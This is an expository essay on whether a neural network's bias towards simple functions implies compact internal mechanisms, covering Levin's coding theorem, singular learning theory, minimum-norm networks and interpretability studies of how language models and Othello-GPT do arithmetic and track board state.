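If the weights were programs for a universal computer, a function could not get its probability from long arrangements alone. This follows from a theorem that *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) credits to Leonid Levin's work of 1974. Weight programs by length as in Solomonoff induction, allow no program to be the beginning of another, and let m(x) be the total weight of all the programs that print x. The coding theorem is

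K(x) = −log₂ m(x), up to a constant that does not depend on x

The shortest program is a term in the sum, so m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). More surprisingly, all the other programs together can't exceed a constant multiple of that term. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains that if k programs of length n print x, some program of length n − log₂ k, plus a constant, prints it too. For example, if 2³⁰ programs of 100 bits print the same string, so does some program of about 70 bits.

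*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) shows where the short program comes from. A procedure runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total for each string, adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever a program of length ℓ prints it. As a string's total grows, the procedure reserves shorter codewords for it. In the notes' example, a five-bit program prints 11011, so the procedure reserves a six-bit codeword for that string. A six-bit program then prints it too, but this doesn't raise the total enough for a shorter codeword. When a three-bit program prints it, the string gets a four-bit codeword. The procedure never runs out of codewords, because the totals of all strings add up to at most one. The short program for x consists of the procedure and a codeword for x. It runs the procedure until that codeword is reserved, then prints the corresponding string.

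The procedure has a fixed length of c bits, so the shortest program always contributes at least roughly 2^(−c) of the probability of x. This lower bound could be tiny, since c might be several hundred, but it doesn't shrink as x becomes more complex. The argument works because a universal computer can run the whole search through its own programs.

### What carries over to a network

An ordinary network can't search through its own weight settings. One half of the theorem survives anyway, because it holds for any distribution D that a program can compute. *The Equivalence of Sampling and Searching* (2010) gives it as

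K(x) ≤ log₂(1/pₓ) + K(D) + a constant

where pₓ is the probability of x and K(D) is the cost of describing D. The bound of Dingle and colleagues rests on the same reasoning. In a network, a function with probability 2⁻²⁰ therefore has a description of 20 bits plus the cost of describing the architecture and the rule for drawing the weights.

We can describe the function by its position in a list that ranks the functions from most to least common among the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ settings. At most 2²⁰ functions can have a probability of 2⁻²⁰ or more, so ours is among the first 2²⁰ and its position fits in 20 bits.

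"Number 613,204 on the list" is a short description of the function, but it isn't a mechanism that any of the networks runs. Decoding it requires running the network at every possible setting. The number doesn't show how a particular setting produces its answers, and it would be the same for the compact core as for the 2⁵⁰⁰ arrangements. The other half of Levin's theorem is missing, since nothing guarantees that the architecture has a compact weight setting for the function, or that such a setting would hold a constant share of the probability.

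A comment on Joar Skalse's post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* poses the same puzzle in two dimensions and leaves it open. Does it take as many bits to reach a single 10-by-10 square as to reach any of 100 scattered 1-by-1 squares? The answer depends on the method. In a 1,000-by-1,000 plane, repeated halving takes about 13 bits to reach the large square but about 20 to reach any particular small one. If two people share a list of random points, however, the first point to land in either region is at around position 10,000, so specifying that position takes about 13 bits in both cases. The probability of a function is like the second method, because it depends on the total area and not on the number of pieces.

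### Coding theorems with a time limit

Decoding the ranked list would take an impractically long time. Levin's theorem also puts no upper limit on the time needed to recover x from its short description, as Lu, Oliveira and Zimand (2022) note in *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*. They study how much of the theorem still holds when decoding must be fast. Their results cover random networks, since drawing some weights and writing out the truth table takes little time relative to the table's length.

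One measure Lu and colleagues use, rKt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so doubling the time adds one bit. The program may use random numbers, but it must print x at least two times in three. They prove that if an efficient sampler produces x with probability δ, rKt(x) is at most 2 log₂(1/δ), plus terms that grow much more slowly. For our function, the bound is 40 bits instead of 20, plus those terms. An efficient algorithm can find the description, but if a strong cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can achieve a factor below 2.

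The factor falls to the optimal value of 1 under another measure, pKᵗ, which lets the sender and receiver share a random string, much like the shared list of points. For a network, the description could be "use draw 900,000 on our list". The receiver can quickly use this to find weights that compute the function, but these are typical weights and may contain a jumble of parts. So even if weights have a short description that can be decoded quickly, they may not implement a compact mechanism.

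Much less is known about programs that can't use random numbers. Antunes and Fortnow obtained an optimal coding theorem for Kt, the version of rKt without randomness, but only under a strong unproved assumption. Hu, Lu and Oliveira, in *Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds*, show that even a very weak coding theorem for Kt is equivalent to EXP ≠ BPP, the unproved statement that some problem solvable in exponential time has no fast randomised algorithm. The difficulty arises even for a sampler that prints the same string almost every time, though that string might seem to have an obvious short description. For programs that can use random numbers but must run within a fixed polynomial time limit, *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) reports no optimal coding theorem beyond distributions computable in polynomial time.

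All these theorems concern programs in general, so they don't show whether a network with a limited number of layers could run the short program.

### Two mechanisms behind one probability

Suppose that a function picks the next step through a maze, and that it can be computed either by a planner, which searches ahead through possible routes, or by a rule collection, which adds up many small rules about local patterns of walls. In this invented example, the weight settings that produce a planner have a total volume of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, and those that produce a rule collection have a total volume of 2⁻⁵⁴⁰.

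The function's probability is the sum of the two volumes, which differs from 2⁻⁵⁴⁰ by less than one part in 10¹⁸. Among random networks that compute the function, the odds are 2⁶⁰ to 1 in favour of a rule collection. Swapping the two volumes reverses the odds but doesn't change the function's probability, so we can't work out the odds from the probability alone.

Training data also don't help distinguish the two mechanisms if learning amounts to picking at random among the weight settings that fit the data. Both mechanisms give the same answer to every maze, so any data set fits both or neither.

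The rarer mechanism may also be the more compact one. Suppose a planner fixes 620 bits and there are 2²⁰ ways to place it in the network, which gives a total probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. A rule collection fixes 900 bits, but 2³⁶⁰ different collections would work, which gives 2⁻⁵⁴⁰. The planner fixes 280 fewer bits but is 2⁶⁰ times less likely, because there are so many more ways to build a rule collection. On a universal computer, Levin's theorem would limit this effect, since a total probability of 2⁻⁵⁴⁰ would require a single program of about 540 bits plus a constant.

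### Bushnaq's error bound

How far a network resembles a universal computer is therefore important, and Lucius Bushnaq addresses this in *From SLT to AIT*, a post he wrote at the company Goodfire AI. He compares Solomonoff induction with a Bayesian learner that works with a network's weights. The learner starts from a uniform prior over weights in a bounded region, updates it after each example, and predicts yes-or-no labels by averaging over all the settings. For any function f that the network can compute, he derives a bound of the form

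learner's total error ≤ f's total error + nε + C(f, ε)

Here n is the number of examples, and ε is any positive tolerance. Errors are measured in bits, and a correct label adds more bits the less likely the learner considered it. C(f, ε) is the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume of weight settings to the volume of those that match f to within ε on every input.

If the settings that match f have volume 2⁻²⁰, the learner does at most 20 bits worse than f over the run, apart from the tolerance. For the maze function, the bound is 540 bits. It would still be 540 if all the matching settings were planners, because C counts every matching setting regardless of its mechanism.

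Unlike most bounds of this kind, Bushnaq's doesn't assume that all the examples come independently from one fixed distribution, so it still holds if a learner trains on photographs of animals outdoors and then classifies animals indoors. The tradeoff is that settings count towards the volume only if they match f on every possible input, not just on average. The bound is for Bayesian learning, which gradient descent at best approximates.

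Bushnaq then states two conjectures about how a network's prior compares with that of a universal computer with limited time and memory. The first is that a learner using programs would do almost as well as one using a network, with some extra loss from having to describe the architecture. He guesses that something like this is true, because a universal computer with enough time can simulate the network. The second is that, conversely, a learner using a network would do almost as well as one using programs. He thinks this is generally false, since many architectures can't simulate a universal computer. His definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials.

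The second conjecture is more useful for the step from functions to mechanisms. A natural way to prove it is to store a program in the weights along with the machinery to run it, which would give a compact mechanism a volume of about 2^(−K). Bushnaq at first expected this to work for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can simulate a universal computer, but his attempts at a proof failed because of the spare weights.

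A universal computer never reads the bits after the end of a program, so those bits are free. In a network, the spare units remain connected. A very negative offset can silence a ReLU unit, and the unit's other weights can then take almost any value as long as they don't overwhelm the offset. But the offset is no longer free, and such losses add up. In the 1,000-weight network with the five-weight core, if each of the other 995 weights lost one of its eight bits of freedom, the volume of the core would fall from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰¹⁵.

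### The learning coefficient

As the tolerance ε shrinks, fewer weight settings qualify. Singular learning theory, which builds on the work of Sumio Watanabe, studies how quickly this happens. Measure a setting's error by its average over the data distribution. As Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, describe, under a smoothness condition the volume of the settings with error at most ε is proportional to

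ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

when ε is small. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity m has a smaller effect. Each halving of the permitted error costs about λ bits of volume.

Suppose a network has two weights and its error is w₁² + w₂². The settings with error at most ε form a disc with area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the error is just w₁² and the second weight is free, the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. A low λ therefore means that the weights around a solution can change a lot with little increase in error.

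Urdshals and colleagues relate λ to description length through a two-part code, in which a sender first names a probability distribution from the model and then uses it to encode n data points. This code is longer than the best possible code by an amount that grows like λ log n. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that some weight setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. They also tested the relation on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by compressing the weights until the model's error rose by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated λ were less compressible, and when compression meant rounding the weights to fewer bits, the relation was linear over much of training. This agreement supports the λ estimates but doesn't prove them correct, because nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer.

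This is evidence about the weights and not just the function. However, λ describes only the surroundings of one solution. It reflects the free weights around a compact core but not how many separate arrangements exist. With enough data, λ log n outweighs any such count, but the amount needed can be large. A count of 2⁵⁰⁰ arrangements contributes 500 bits, which is enough to offset a difference of 25 in λ with a million examples, where log₂ n is about 20.

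Skalse, who worked on the 2019 proof about perceptrons, argues in his post that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks do well on new inputs. His counterexample is a learner with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four or less. Its parameters are arranged so that they can vary more freely around a complicated polynomial than around a simple one that also fits the data. The theory applies to this learner, yet the learner is biased towards the complicated polynomial. He argues that λ depends on how the parameters map to functions, which the theory doesn't specify. To conclude that a low λ means a simple function, one also has to assume that the map favours simple functions, which he thinks is probably true of neural networks.

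The mathematician Daniel Murfet replied that λ measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct setting within a given model, and was never meant to be a model-free measure like Kolmogorov complexity. He wasn't sure that Skalse's original example had the claimed coefficients, but he accepted that such learners exist. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can do well on new inputs at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks do so in practice. Skalse agreed that this was exactly his criticism, so the two now disagree little about the mathematics.

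Another reply in the thread gives a reason to expect low λ and few parts to go together in networks. Suppose the data come from a network with three hidden units and the learner has four. The spare unit can be off, or it can share another unit's work in any proportion, so the best weights can vary in some directions without changing the function. If the data come from a network with four units, these directions disappear. Skalse objected that this assumes small networks are a good match for the world. The objection matters more for explaining success on real data than for the link between few parts and low λ, although the argument for that link is only a sketch.

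λ depends on a weight setting and the settings near it, so it can differ between two mechanisms that compute the same function. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, show this for Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers. In their setup, a universal machine misreads each entry of a program's code with some probability, and they count the patterns of misreadings that make the output wrong. Misreadings can affect two programs with identical outputs differently, and a Bayesian learner can then come to prefer one of them.

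Data couldn't change the odds in the maze example because it counted only settings that compute the function exactly. With continuous weights, settings that come close also count, and more data exclude more of them, at a rate that depends on λ. If planners had a λ of 25 and rule collections 30, going from a thousand examples to a million would shift the odds towards planners by a factor of 1,000⁵, or about 2⁵⁰. That would reduce an initial disadvantage of 2⁶⁰ to about 2¹⁰.

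A mechanism with a low λ doesn't always have few parts. Murfet and Troiani find that a machine that corrects errors as it runs has a limit on how high its λ can be, because many misreadings do no harm. But error correction requires extra machinery, so a preference for low λ can favour a more elaborate mechanism.

### The network with the smallest weights

Functions and weights are more tightly linked if we consider only the best network for each function instead of a typical one. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, defines "best" as having the smallest weight norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values raised to some power p of at least 1. For p = 2 this is the sum of their squares. He proves that

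smallest norm / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where δ is the spacing between allowed weight values, and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

The theorem covers looped transformers, which are universal computers because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly and have a memory that grows as they run. Each weight must be a multiple of δ below a fixed maximum. The theorem does not apply to ordinary networks with a fixed number of layers, because they are not universal.

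The proof goes in both directions. Any network with N nonzero weights can be described in about N log₂ N bits, most of which record where those weights are. In the other direction, Musat stores an arbitrary program in a large matrix by choosing which entries are zero. A small circuit reads the program, and the rest of the network runs it.

The weights of the network with the smallest norm can therefore be described in about K(f) bits, so in this case a short description of the function does imply a short description of the weights. But the approximation becomes accurate very slowly as programs get longer. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, whereas the matrix in Musat's construction would need about 376,000.

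Musat says his main results cover only the global optimum, not training. Training often includes weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights but doesn't guarantee that they reach the smallest norm. He also examined whether random weights give a prior like Solomonoff's in these networks, and his partial results are negative. If each weight is drawn independently and the network grows without limit, either networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare or almost no networks ever produce output. In the first case, he leaves open whether the resulting prior over programs might still be sensible.

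### The network with the shortest description

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) choose the network whose weights have the shortest description. They work with ordinary feedforward ReLU networks, which don't need to be universal. The data come from a short program in a simple language with variables, loops, comparisons and basic arithmetic. They show how to turn any such program into a network that gives the same answers for all inputs up to a limit N. If the program has L statements and V variables, and no variable exceeds B, the network's description takes at most a constant times L³V² ln B bits. The description can be this short because a repeated stretch of weights can be written as one copy and a count.

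Given enough random examples without errors, the network with the shortest description that fits them all is probably accurate. Its description can't be longer than that of the network built from the program, and only a limited number of networks have descriptions that short. A network that is wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs fits n random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so with enough examples it is unlikely that any inaccurate network with such a short description fits them all.

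One of Chatterjee and Sudijono's examples is testing whether a number up to N is prime. The error rate is at most of the order of (ln N)/n. When N is one billion, always answering "not prime" is wrong only about 5 percent of the time, so a useful network must be wrong much less often. They calculate that n must be much larger than (ln N)², which here is about 430. However, the constants are large, since their pseudocode for the test has seven statements and seven variables, so L³V² is about 17,000.

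The guarantee covers the network's answers and the length of its description, so the network may not use the same loops as the program to test for primes. The guarantee also doesn't apply to gradient descent, which doesn't search for the shortest description. In the 1,000-weight example, 2⁷⁹⁸⁰ settings of the weights compute the function, and a learner that picks one of them at random has practically no chance of finding the one with the shortest description.

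## Working out how many small rules add up to one simple function

A typical weight setting that computes a simple function may use a compact mechanism or many small rules. In subtraction, for example, many rules together can get every answer right, even though each one only narrows the answer down a little.

### A bag of 110 rules

Suppose the possible answers run from 0 to 999. One hundred rules each cover a block of ten numbers: 0 to 9, 10 to 19, and so on up to 990 to 999. If the answer lies in a rule's block, the rule adds one point to every number in that block. Ten more rules each cover a last digit. If the answer ends in 8, for example, the rule for 8 adds one point to every number ending in 8. The output is the number with the most points.

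For 226 − 68, one rule adds a point to each of the ten numbers in the block 150 to 159, and another adds a point to each of the 100 numbers ending in 8. Only 158 gets two points. The other nine numbers in the block and the other 99 ending in 8 get one point each, and the remaining 891 get none. Each block contains exactly one number with a given last digit, so the 110 rules compute subtraction exactly.

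Each rule takes several hidden units to build. If d is the first number minus the second, the block rule for 150 to 159 can use four ReLU units:

ReLU(d − 149) − ReLU(d − 150) − ReLU(d − 159) + ReLU(d − 160)

This equals 1 when d is a whole number from 150 to 159 and 0 for every other whole number. The rule for last digit 8 can use ten units like those in the four-case network, one for each pair of last digits whose difference ends in 8, such as 6 and 8. The whole bag then has 500 hidden units. A lookup table would need 500,500, one for each pair of numbers up to 999 whose difference isn't negative.

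Other bags of rules compute the same function. Thirty rules are enough if ten vote on the hundreds digit, ten on the tens digit and ten on the last digit. A bag of 31 rules also works if they vote on the remainders after dividing the answer by 7, 11 and 13. These remainders identify the answer because 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001, and no two answers below 1,001 share all three. A bag could also have 1,000 rules, one for each answer.

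Removing a rule changes the function. Without the rule for last digit 8, the problem 226 − 68 gets only the block's votes, and all ten numbers from 150 to 159 tie. Each of the 100 answers that end in 8 ends up in a ten-way tie like this, while the other 900 answers stay correct. Removing the block rule for 150 to 159 instead would affect only ten answers, but each would tie with 99 other numbers.

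### The cost of exceptions

A bag that is nearly correct computes subtraction plus some exceptions. To count the cost, let negative answers wrap around, so that 68 − 226 gives 842. The table then has a million entries, and the Python rule `(a-b)%1000` describes it in 80 bits. Now suppose a network gets 100 of the entries wrong, with no pattern to them. Naming which 100 takes

log₂ (number of ways to choose 100 entries from 1,000,000) ≈ 1,470 bits

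and giving the wrong answers takes about 1,000 bits more.

The bag without the rule for last digit 8 makes far more errors, but the function it computes has a much shorter description. If ties go to the smallest number, every answer that should end in 8 ends in 0. That makes 100,000 entries wrong, but one extra clause in the program covers them all. A bias towards simple functions therefore penalises errors without a pattern much more than errors with one. It does not by itself penalise the number of rules, since a bag of any size that makes no errors computes the same simple function.

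The penalty applies to each set of exceptions separately. As in the sampling experiments, there are so many complex functions that together they can be about as likely as the simple one until training data rule them out. If half the table is used for training, the chance that 100 scattered exceptions all fall outside the training data is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but a single exception does so half the time. So a network with this bias could still make a few stray errors.

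### Neurons that respond to number patterns

Some language models appear to do arithmetic with a much larger and less orderly set of rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training on arithmetic. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. In these four models, each number up to a limit of 520 or 1,000 is one token, so the model has to produce the entire answer to "226-68=" in one step.

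A transformer's two kinds of component are attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which are blocks of hidden units, or neurons, like those in the digit networks. To find out which components matter, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching. They ran one prompt, such as "226-68=", but replaced one component's output with its output for another prompt, such as "21+17=". If this makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component contributes to the answer. Most MLP layers had a noticeable effect, but very few attention heads did. In Llama3-8B, six heads were enough for each of addition, subtraction and division, and multiplication needed 20.

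The team then tested whether these components were sufficient. They replaced the output of everything outside the subnetwork with its average over many arithmetic prompts and measured the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit. On a scale where 0 means every component has its average output and 1 is the intact model, the subnetwork's score, called faithfulness, averaged 0.96 across the four operations. It was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90. The model answers all the test prompts correctly, so the score doesn't measure whether the subnetwork accounts for the model's mistakes.

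In the second half of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for high faithfulness. That is 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each operation. Roughly 45 percent of each operation's important neurons are unique to it. Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One is highly active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180. Another responds when the two numbers are equal and raises the logit of 0. Some respond to only one of the inputs, such as a first number below 50, and these often pass information to later layers instead of directly promoting an answer.

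Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons' activity patterns into types, mainly ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and wrote a program to match neurons to rules of these types. For each candidate rule, the program lists the prompts that satisfy the rule and an equal number of prompts for which the neuron is most active or contributes most to the right answer. If the lists overlap by at least 60 percent, the neuron counts as following the rule. By this test, 91 percent of the top neurons matched at least one rule. These matches are approximate, since up to 40 percent of the prompts can differ. The team also acknowledges as a limitation that people chose the types by looking at the activity patterns.

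The team tested whether the rules matter by switching off selected neurons in two ablation experiments. In the first, they switched off every neuron that matched one rule. Accuracy fell more on prompts that satisfied the rule than on other prompts, with an average drop of 29 points from 95 percent. The 110-rule bag would lose more accuracy, since it has only one rule for each last digit. In the model, a rule's neurons don't respond to every prompt that satisfies the rule, and each prompt also sets off several other rules. In the second experiment, the team switched off neurons from the rules that each prompt satisfied. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

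The model's errors don't seem to come from having too few rules. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average. Those neurons added less in total to the right answer's logit, which suggests that errors occur when this total is too low. However, the difference in totals and the sample were both small.

The team also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance (step 23,000) to the last (step 143,000). The rules present at the last checkpoint appeared gradually, and even at earlier checkpoints they accounted for an average of 79 percent of all the rules' contribution. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. The team found no sign of an earlier algorithm that the rules replaced. However, Pythia is poor at arithmetic even at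 the end of training, with 4 percent accuracy when subtracting numbers up to 300.

Llama3-8B answers 96 percent of the same subtractions correctly, so it gets about 1,800 of the 45,451 with non-negative answers wrong. If those errors had no pattern, specifying which answers are wrong would take about 11,000 bits, while the rule for subtraction takes fewer than 100. The model is therefore evidence that many small rules can closely approximate a simple function, but the function it actually computes is different and may be far more complex.

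Later work suggests that models use the same neurons when a problem is posed in different formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats, with the greatest overlap at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of errors in addition and subtraction. This shows that the shared neurons carry the answer, but it is weaker evidence about how they compute it, because the copied activity comes from layers where the answer is already readable.

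### Numbers as positions on dials

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a mechanism that looks more like a single algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The mechanism can be pictured as a dial with T marks, on which the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T. On a dial with ten marks, 8 and 18 sit at the same place, so the position gives only the last digit. Two numbers are added by adding their angles. For 18 + 4, the hand moves four marks on from 8 and ends at 2, the last digit of 22.

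The position on a dial is a pair of numbers, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), which researchers call Fourier features. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that nine values describe much of how the models represent a number: the pairs for dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks, and one value that grows steadily with n. They propose that the models use the dials for the two inputs to compute the dials for the sum. Earlier work on small networks trained on modular addition called this method the Clock algorithm.

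To test this, they ran a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the model's internal state for that number with a state for the right one. The real state raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. A nine-value approximation built from the dials raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The dials did less well on other tasks, and were worse than a general-purpose compression of the state for division by five, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

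Kantamneni and Tegmark also modelled individual neurons in GPT-J. The model could solve 80 percent of the prompts with just 4,587 neurons, about 1 percent of the total. Formulas based on the dials reproduced about 75 percent of these neurons' performance. Each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, so describing all 4,587 neurons takes about 124,000 numbers, even though the mechanism may use only a few kinds of feature.

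Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns the dials for the two inputs into dials for their sum. They suspect the models use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They also accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods working together, particularly in Llama3.1-8B, where dials for the sum had less effect than in the other models.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closer to filling this gap. They asked Llama3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than doing the addition itself on a 12-month cycle. When the team copied part of the internal state from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14.

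They traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 percent of that layer. The neurons form separate groups for dials with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 marks. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86 percent. The rest of the model stayed intact in both tests, so the 28 neurons are not the whole mechanism. This figure is also not directly comparable with the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues counted over 16 layers.

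### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts can describe the same behaviour in a single neuron. One neuron found by Feucht and colleagues combines two signals, one for first numbers that are multiples of five and another for second numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by five. Nikankin and colleagues would call that a remainder rule. In the periodic account, the neuron pushes the hand of a five-mark dial in a particular direction, and the combined pushes from all the neurons in its group move the hand to the position of the sum.

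Each dial can also contribute a score for each candidate answer, equal to the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the true sum on that dial. For 18 + 4, three of the candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | 2 marks | 5 marks | 10 marks | 100 marks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 23 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

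The 100-mark dial alone barely separates 22 from 23. Adding the two-mark dial, which shows only whether a number is even, makes the difference much larger. Feucht and colleagues saw this effect in the model when they switched off just two neurons, one that responds to odd sums and one to even sums, and probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. The 100-mark dial has to separate 22 from 32 almost by itself. The evidence for this is weaker because the team suspects that its set of 28 neurons is missing some with long periods.

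The accounts disagree about what ties the rules together. In a true bag, the rules are unrelated and have to be listed one by one, whereas a short formula could generate most of the list if the rules all come from a few dials. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism, because many of their rules concern ranges or digit patterns and their account also covers multiplication and division. Some of their categories are remainders after division by numbers such as 7 or 13, which don't fit dials based on 2, 5 and 10. The periodic account would be incomplete if neurons following these remainder rules contribute much to the computation, but the loose 60 percent criterion makes it hard to know how many neurons really follow them.

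Other studies also find more order than "unrelated rules" suggests. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and last digit across a range of models, much like the bag of 30 rules. It also cites Lindsey and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one pathway for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. The 110-rule bag also handles these two separately. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar split in a 2024 study of Fourier features, with MLP layers approximating the size and attention layers handling remainders.

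Finding periodic number representations in a network isn't enough to establish that it uses the Clock algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that all the language models it examined have such representations, but that models with similar representations can differ fundamentally in how the periodic structure functions. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) still treats whether models add with an algorithm or with heuristics as an open question, and tries to connect the two with a layer-by-layer account of Llama-3-8B.

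Part of the addition mechanism in the Llama models appears to have a regular structure, so it may have a shorter description than its number of neurons suggests. The evidence for such structure in multiplication and division is much weaker. No team has yet replaced a whole model's arithmetic with a short list of rules or dials and reproduced all its answers, including the wrong ones.

### Patterns in the errors of larger models

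How much exceptions complicate the description of a function depends on how regular the errors are. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several leading models from 2025 and earlier on 10,000 additions each, with numbers of 1 to 100 digits. Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. The other is the close carry, where the model carries a one when the column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

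Some misalignment follows a simple pattern. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. Close carries are less regular, because each one seems to fail independently with the same probability. Knowing where and how they fail still shortens a list of exceptions. About 19 percent of columns in random sums add up to 9 or 10, so naming the column takes about 2.4 fewer bits. The wrong digit is always off by one in a known direction, which saves about three more. But the list must still identify which close carries failed. This assumes that the same sum fails every time. If the failures come from randomness in choosing the output, they aren't part of a fixed function.

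A noisy internal signal could produce such errors. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) models the carry as a continuous value that the network estimates with some noise and then rounds down. If the true value is 1.1, the network makes a mistake when noise pushes its estimate below 1. For sums of three numbers, the fitted noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so this happens about 2 percent of the time. For sums of five numbers, the standard deviation is 0.25, and the chance rises to about 34 percent. *Close enough?* cites a related finding by Štefánik and colleagues, who could predict a model's accuracy from how closely its output representation followed a sine wave.

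Error patterns are only indirect evidence of mechanism. Close carries would be difficult both for a network with noisy dials and for a bag of rules whose votes are nearly tied. Bie and colleagues studied only the outputs, and such models may write out or perform intermediate steps that the single-step experiments excluded.

### Rules in Othello-GPT

Nikankin and colleagues cite concurrent work on the board game Othello as another example of a network using many heuristics. In Othello, a player places a disc so that a straight line of one or more of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. The discs in between then change colour. Other researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights, on sequences of random legal moves. Given the moves so far, it predicts which moves are legal next. A short program can compute this function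 exactly.

Earlier evidence suggested that the Othello network represents the board internally. A simple classifier can read off whether each square is blank, "mine" or "yours", and editing that representation changes which moves the network predicts. In 2024, the Othello team investigated how the network computes the board state and how it uses that state to predict legal moves.

For the second step, they listed 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal. Each pattern specifies a square to play on, a direction, and a number of opposing discs to flip. They then compared the activity of single neurons with these patterns on 60,000 boards. They used the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a neuron is active on every board with one of its patterns and on no others. In three of the later layers, neurons dedicated to a single move matched 75.2 percent of the patterns with a score above 0.99. Including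 all neurons and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the share to 90.6 percent.

The team also switched off pattern neurons, because a neuron can match a pattern without affecting the output. In the middle layers, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percent on average and left other moves almost unchanged. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15 percent on average, so those neurons suppress legal moves. The team attributes this to training on random legal moves, which requires the network to spread probability evenly among them.

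There is less evidence about how the network works out the board. The team described one rule in detail. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, the rule pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct the error. The team's best guess was that the network uses only a bag of independent heuristics, but they said they could not rule out a single succinct algorithm alongside the rules. They also worried that Othello-GPT is much too large for its task, and so can memorise rules that a smaller network would not have room for.

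A later project, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tested a particular set of rules for flipping discs. For each move, its author worked out which rules applied, left the neurons that matched them unchanged, and replaced the other neurons' activity with averages. If the matching neurons did the flipping, the network should still have flipped the right discs. In most layers, it did no better than when the author replaced every neuron's activity with averages. It did better only in later layers, where many more neurons matched the rules and were therefore left unchanged.

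The author calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, but warns that it covers only one set of rules and that the code may contain a bug. The evidence concerns how the network updates the board. It doesn't contradict the finding that single neurons detect the patterns for legal moves, which the project didn't test.

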